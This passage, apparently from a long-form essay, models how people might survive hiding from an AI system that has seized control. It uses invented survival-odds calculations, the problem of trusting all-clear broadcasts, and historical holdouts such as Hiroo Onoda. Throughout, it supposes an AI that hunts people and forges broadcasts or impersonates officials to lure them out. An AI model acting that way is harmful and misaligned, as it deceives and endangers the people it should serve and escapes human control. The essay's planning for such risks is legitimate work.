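chance of outlasting the danger = r ÷ (r + d) × (1 − e^(−(r + d) × T))

The following results are an illustration. Nobody has measured r or d for an AI system, and all the inputs are invented.

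| Supplies last | r = 1%, d = 5% | r = 1%, d = 1% | r = 10%, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| One year | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Ten years | 8% | 9% | 52% |
| 30 years | 14% | 23% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 17% | 50% | 67% |

If the danger has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year (r), it lasts 100 years on average. Two weeks of supplies are almost useless against it, even in a perfectly hidden shelter. For short stays, the chance that the danger ends before the supplies run out is roughly r × T, where T is the length of the stay in years, so doubling the food roughly doubles the chance.

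For long stays, concealment matters more than extra supplies. In the first column, a group that doubled its supplies from 30 years to 60 would raise its chance from 14 to 16 per cent. If it instead halved its discovery rate, to the 2.5 per cent a year suggested by the Korean tunnels, its chance would rise to 19 per cent. Even unlimited supplies cannot raise the chance above r ÷ (r + d).

The model leaves out deaths not caused by searchers. If illness, fire or fighting destroyed one group in 50 each year, the 14 per cent would fall to about 11. The model also treats r and d as fixed and unrelated, but the fighting that brought a system down might expose shelters, and larger stores would require more deliveries for searchers to trace. By the time the system ended, people might also be unable to farm the land it had heated or built over.

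Uncertainty about r also lowers the chance of success. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 2 per cent chance of ending each year. The average yearly chance is still 1 per cent, but with unlimited supplies and a discovery rate of 1 per cent, the chance of success is 33 per cent instead of 50. A long wait would not settle whether the danger can end, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. In this example, a group that saw the system still in control after 30 years should lower its estimate of the chance that the danger can end from 50 to about 35 per cent.

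The formula also counts cases in which the danger ends without the group noticing. People with 30 years of supplies could deal with this by staying until the food ran out. In the first column, groups still hidden then would have a 46 per cent chance of coming out to safety and would otherwise meet the system. People with unlimited supplies could stay for ever, so they would need some way to learn that it was safe to leave.

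### Why no meter can give the all-clear

No instrument can show that an AI system has lost control of the world. People could listen for radio traffic, look for lights at night or watch for aircraft, but a system that used cables and needed no lights might produce none of these signs.

A wrecked data centre would not prove that it was safe to come out either. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that stopping one copy of a system that runs in many places ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that copy or someone can stop them too.

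News from other people would help, if the group could trust it. Cold War shelter managers expected the local control centre or the radio to tell them when to leave. An AI system in control could run the radio station, imitate a familiar official and announce that the danger was over. It wouldn't need to know where anyone was hiding, and a single broadcast might bring many groups out at once.

How much an all-clear is worth depends on how likely it would be if it were false. Suppose a group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger has ended. If it has, there is a 90 per cent chance that survivors will broadcast the news. If it hasn't, there is a 30 per cent chance that the system will send a false message. On hearing an all-clear, the group should put the chance of safety at

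(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 per cent

If a secret code cut the chance of a false message to 3 per cent, the answer would rise to 88 per cent. These inputs are also invented, but the comparison shows why a broadcast alone would be a poor reason to come out.

People who disbelieve every message avoid this trap but may stay long after the danger has ended. How sure they should be before leaving depends on what they would lose by waiting. If a year of freedom is worth two years in the shelter, the shelter is perfectly safe, and leaving too early means death, it makes sense to leave once the chance that it is safe outside passes 50 per cent. If the shelter is risky or food is running out, a lower chance is enough.

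### Hiroo Onoda's 29 years

For almost three decades, Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, refused to believe a true all-clear. He landed on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders never to surrender. His commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, told him it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens we'll come back for you", according to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*. After American troops took the island, Onoda and three other soldiers hid in its mountains.

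In October 1945 Onoda and his companions saw a leaflet saying the war had ended on 15 August. They decided it was false because people had shot at them since then. Aircraft later dropped a surrender order from a Japanese general and, in 1952, letters and photographs from the men's families. Friends and relatives also called to them over loudspeakers. The Independent, a British newspaper, reports that Onoda later told an interviewer the leaflets were "filled with mistakes", which he took as a sign of an American plot.

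Searchers also left newspapers in the jungle, which Onoda read and dismissed as propaganda. According to Taipei Times (2014), he believed that the United States had set up a puppet government in Tokyo and that it was behind the appeals. American military planes often flew over the island during the Vietnam War, and he took them as proof that his own war was still going on. In his book, Onoda describes how he convinced himself and his companions, according to *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), a Philippine newspaper article.

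Once Onoda assumed that the enemy controlled the leaflets, newspapers and broadcasts, better evidence from those sources could not change his mind, because a more convincing message could be a more careful trick. He was wrong about the Americans, but the same suspicion would be much more reasonable if an AI system controlled a country's communications.

In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, went looking for Onoda. Suzuki camped in lonely clearings until Onoda called out to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*. Onoda said he would stop fighting only if he received an order relieving him of duty (WGBH, *Japanese soldier who fought on for 29 years after WWII dies*, 2014). The Japanese government then found Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, and flew him to Lubang, where he read out the order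 on 9 March. Onoda surrendered the next day.

Because of his mistake, Onoda and his companions reportedly killed up to 30 islanders, most of them farmers and fishermen whom they treated as enemies. According to HistoryNet, victims' families remembered killings that his autobiography left out.

Onoda may also have known that the war was over. The historian Beatrice Trefalt doubts that he was unaware of it, because he had newspapers and a transistor radio, and the ghostwriter of his autobiography later said that he knew. His story is good evidence that a person can find a reason to reject each true message, but weaker evidence of what he believed.

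### Agreed signals and scouts

Taniguchi's visit worked much like a prearranged signal. Onoda knew his face and had heard the original promise from him, which gave him a reason for trust that a leaflet could not. But if Taniguchi had died in the war, nobody else could have given the signal. Such a signal can also show who is speaking without showing whether that person is free or telling the truth. If the Americans really had been deceiving Onoda, they could have captured Taniguchi and forced him to read the same order.

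A group could agree on a code before it hid, such as a list of random words for someone outside to broadcast when it was safe to come out. That person would not need to know where the shelter was, and the group could listen without answering. An AI system would be unlikely to guess the words, but it might find the list or force someone who had it to reveal it.

Dividing the code among several people would make it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each holder independently has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and being free to signal if the danger ends, and a 30 per cent chance of giving the system their part if it doesn't.

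| Who must contribute to the code | Chance of a true signal if the danger has ended | Chance that the system can forge it if not |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 50% | 30% |
| Any two of three holders | 50% | 22% |
| All three holders | 13% | 3% |

Requiring all three almost removes the risk of forgery, but the group would probably never hear a true signal. It would then need another source of news, or it could, like Onoda, keep waiting for the only message it would believe.

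The Jewish families hiding in Priest's Grotto learned that the Germans had left when a friendly peasant dropped a message in a bottle down the entrance shaft. They needed someone outside who knew where they were and whom they trusted with their lives. People hiding from an AI system might have nobody like that left.

Scouts could check whether the threat had ended, but they might lead searchers back to the shelter. Suppose each trip has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the shelter. A trip every year would raise the model's discovery rate from 5 to 7 per cent a year and lower the chance of success with unlimited supplies from 17 to 12.5 per cent. A trip every five years would lower it only to about 16 per cent. The group would then learn that the threat had ended two and a half years late on average, a small delay in a stay of several decades.

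Scouts could reduce the danger to the others by not coming back, and instead leaving a mark on a distant hill that the group could see from the shelter. But if no mark appeared, the group would not know whether the scouts had been caught by the system, died in an accident, or found a better life elsewhere. Even a scout who returned could report only on the places they had visited, and finding no machines in one valley would be weak evidence about the rest of the continent.

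Damn Interesting, a popular history website, describes a safer way for strangers to make contact. Suzuki and Onoda agreed on a meeting place away from Onoda's camp, where Onoda later found a note from Suzuki. He could inspect the place before showing himself. This would offer much less protection against an AI system, because a drone could watch the spot for months.

### People leave one at a time

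Planners often assume that everyone in a shelter would leave together. American computer simulations of nuclear war in the 1970s commonly assumed that people in well-equipped shelters would stay inside for seven days, then spend two-thirds of each day there for another 14 days. *Development and Application of a Model of Fallout Shelter Stay Times* (Kinrich, Levit and Maresca, 1978) replaced that assumption with a model in which people leave steadily from the start.

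The researchers reviewed about 700 studies of behaviour in disasters and in confinement, and extracted some 3,000 estimates of how long people had sheltered. The events included tornadoes, floods, explosions, false alarms and wartime bombing. "Shelter" meant anything people used for protection, such as a roof in a flood or the space under a table in an earthquake. The researchers kept only the 576 estimates that came from in or near the disaster area, covered the time before help arrived, and were collected within 30 days.

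They then fitted straight lines to the share of people who had left after t days:

best case: 2.5 + 3.5 × t per cent

worst case: 5.5 + 6 × t per cent

In the best case, people are trained and well managed, have enough food, water and space, and get news from outside. After seven days, 27 per cent of them would have left, compared with 48 per cent in the worst case. The reasons for leaving included thirst, damage to the shelter, boredom, a wish to find family and a lack of instructions. By the fourth day, some people were also leaving because they judged that the danger had passed.

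Kinrich and colleagues applied the model to a hypothetical nuclear attack on Tbilisi, then in the Soviet Union. The model predicted one and a half to two times as many fallout casualties as the seven-day assumption did. Good preparation reduced casualties in the model by a quarter to a third, which suggests that shelter managers can do something about early departures.

The data cover only the first ten days. If the lines continued, the worst-case shelter would be empty after 16 days and the best-case one after 28, but nothing in the data supports extending them that far. The researchers extended them anyway when they simulated an attack on the United States over 21 days. Most of the data came from American disasters, in which people could often see the water fall or the storm pass, so some of those who left may have been right that it was safe.

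The model also excludes experiments in which volunteers lived in fallout shelters, because the volunteers faced no real danger. That is reasonable, but it removes the studies whose living conditions were closest to those in a public shelter. The model is even less informative about people hiding from an enemy who is trying to kill them. The families in Priest's Grotto stayed for 344 days because they knew the danger outside. Of the four soldiers on Lubang, only Yuichi Akatsu left by choice before 1974.

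### What one departure could do

Someone who leaves a hidden shelter too early can endanger everyone in it, whereas someone who leaves a fallout shelter too early mainly harms themselves. Akatsu left Onoda's group without warning in 1949 and surrendered in 1950. He could tell the authorities who was still in the mountains, and the family letters arrived two years later. The others regarded him as a traitor and became more cautious.

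The capture or death of one person can have the same effect. On Guam, woodcutters caught the soldier Bunzo Minagawa in 1960, and his companion Masashi Ito surrendered within days. On Lubang, Kinshichi Kozuka died in a gunfight with police in 1972, while he and Onoda were burning villagers' rice to signal to other Japanese forces. Islanders already knew soldiers were living in the hills, but Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015) says Kozuka's body was the first indisputable proof.

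Even a very low rate of departure would matter in a large group. If each of 100 people had a 1 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one left. If each departure had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the shelter, departures would add about 10 percentage points to the model's annual discovery rate of 5 per cent. That would cut the group's chance of success with unlimited supplies from 17 per cent to about 6 per cent. In a group of ten, the same departure rate would add only about one percentage point.

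Locking people in would be hard to justify and might not work for long. The Office of Civil Defense warned shelter managers that they would have few of a government's usual powers and would depend on at least the tacit consent of the people inside. It also warned that people who received no news would start rumours. After years of silence, someone might become convinced that the danger was over. The group would be safer if it agreed in advance on how a person could leave, where they would go and how long they would wait before contacting anyone. It could also prepare a second shelter that people who left knew nothing about.

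### Stay, disperse, resist or submit

A group that sees no end to the danger can stay where it is, split up, fight the system or live under its rule. The best choice depends on which of the five situations the group faces outside the shelter.

Staying in the shelter makes most sense if the system depends on human workers and is breaking down without them. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, and the group has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, 30 years of supplies would give the group about a two-thirds chance of outlasting it. Staying can also make sense if the system is hunting people but the shelter is very well hidden, especially if the hunt is likely to fade. If governments are still fighting the system, a stay of weeks or months may be enough.

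Dispersing helps most against a hunt, but it works only if the groups know little about one another. Suppose there are ten groups, and finding one gives the system a one in nine chance of finding each of the others. At first, each discovery would lead to about one more on average, and a slightly higher chance could expose most of the network. Groups that kept in touch to share doctors and tools would give searchers more links to follow.

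Small groups can also fail without an enemy finding them. Barnett writes for Warfare History Network that Shoichi Yokoi, the soldier who hid on Guam until 1972, lived at first with two other men. When food ran low, the others moved a short distance away, either to be less conspicuous or because the men did not get along. In 1964 Yokoi found them both dead, apparently from starvation or food poisoning, and he spent the next eight years alone.

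Dispersing could also suit people the system is ignoring, because they could farm open land until its industry reached them. If the system might spare people it knew about, they may do better to contact it before then.

Resistance makes the most sense while control is still contested, because armies, governments and technicians may be able to use the help. In the model, resistance raises r, the chance that the danger ends, but it also raises d, because fighting reveals people. With unlimited supplies, the group's own chance of outlasting the danger improves only if r rises by a larger proportion than d. A campaign of attacks that doubled r from 1 to 2 per cent but tripled d from 5 to 15 per cent would reduce that chance from 17 to 12 per cent.

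Resistance might still benefit other people, because an earlier end to the system's control would help every hidden group, while the added risk of discovery would fall mainly on those who fought. It could therefore be justified even if it was a bad bet for the fighters. But the attacks would need a real chance of weakening the system. Onoda and his men fought for years after their war had ended, and the main results were the deaths of islanders and two of the soldiers.

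Living under the AI system's rule is the best choice if it governs people and treats them tolerably. People outside the shelters might even be better placed than a hidden group to regain some control, since they could keep skills that the system's industry needed and learn how its machines worked. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can reverse their dependence on AI more easily if they retain expertise and working alternatives to it.

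The group might not know whether the system was ruling people or hunting them. Suppose that hiding for 30 years offers a 22 per cent chance of survival if the system hunts people, and 74 per cent if it rules them and searches less. Giving up means certain death if it hunts people, but a 95 per cent chance of survival if it rules them. Hiding is then safer if the group thinks a hunt is more than about 48 per cent likely. This calculation counts only survival. People who highly valued living freely might hide even if a hunt seemed less likely than that, while parents who wanted a normal life for their children might give up even if it seemed more likely.

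A group has a reason to hide first and try to learn how the system treats people outside, because it can still surrender later but may be unable to hide again once it has surrendered. This advantage shrinks if the system punishes people for having hidden, or if the group has no safe way to learn about conditions outside. Without that information, the group could spend years underground and then face the same choice with less food.
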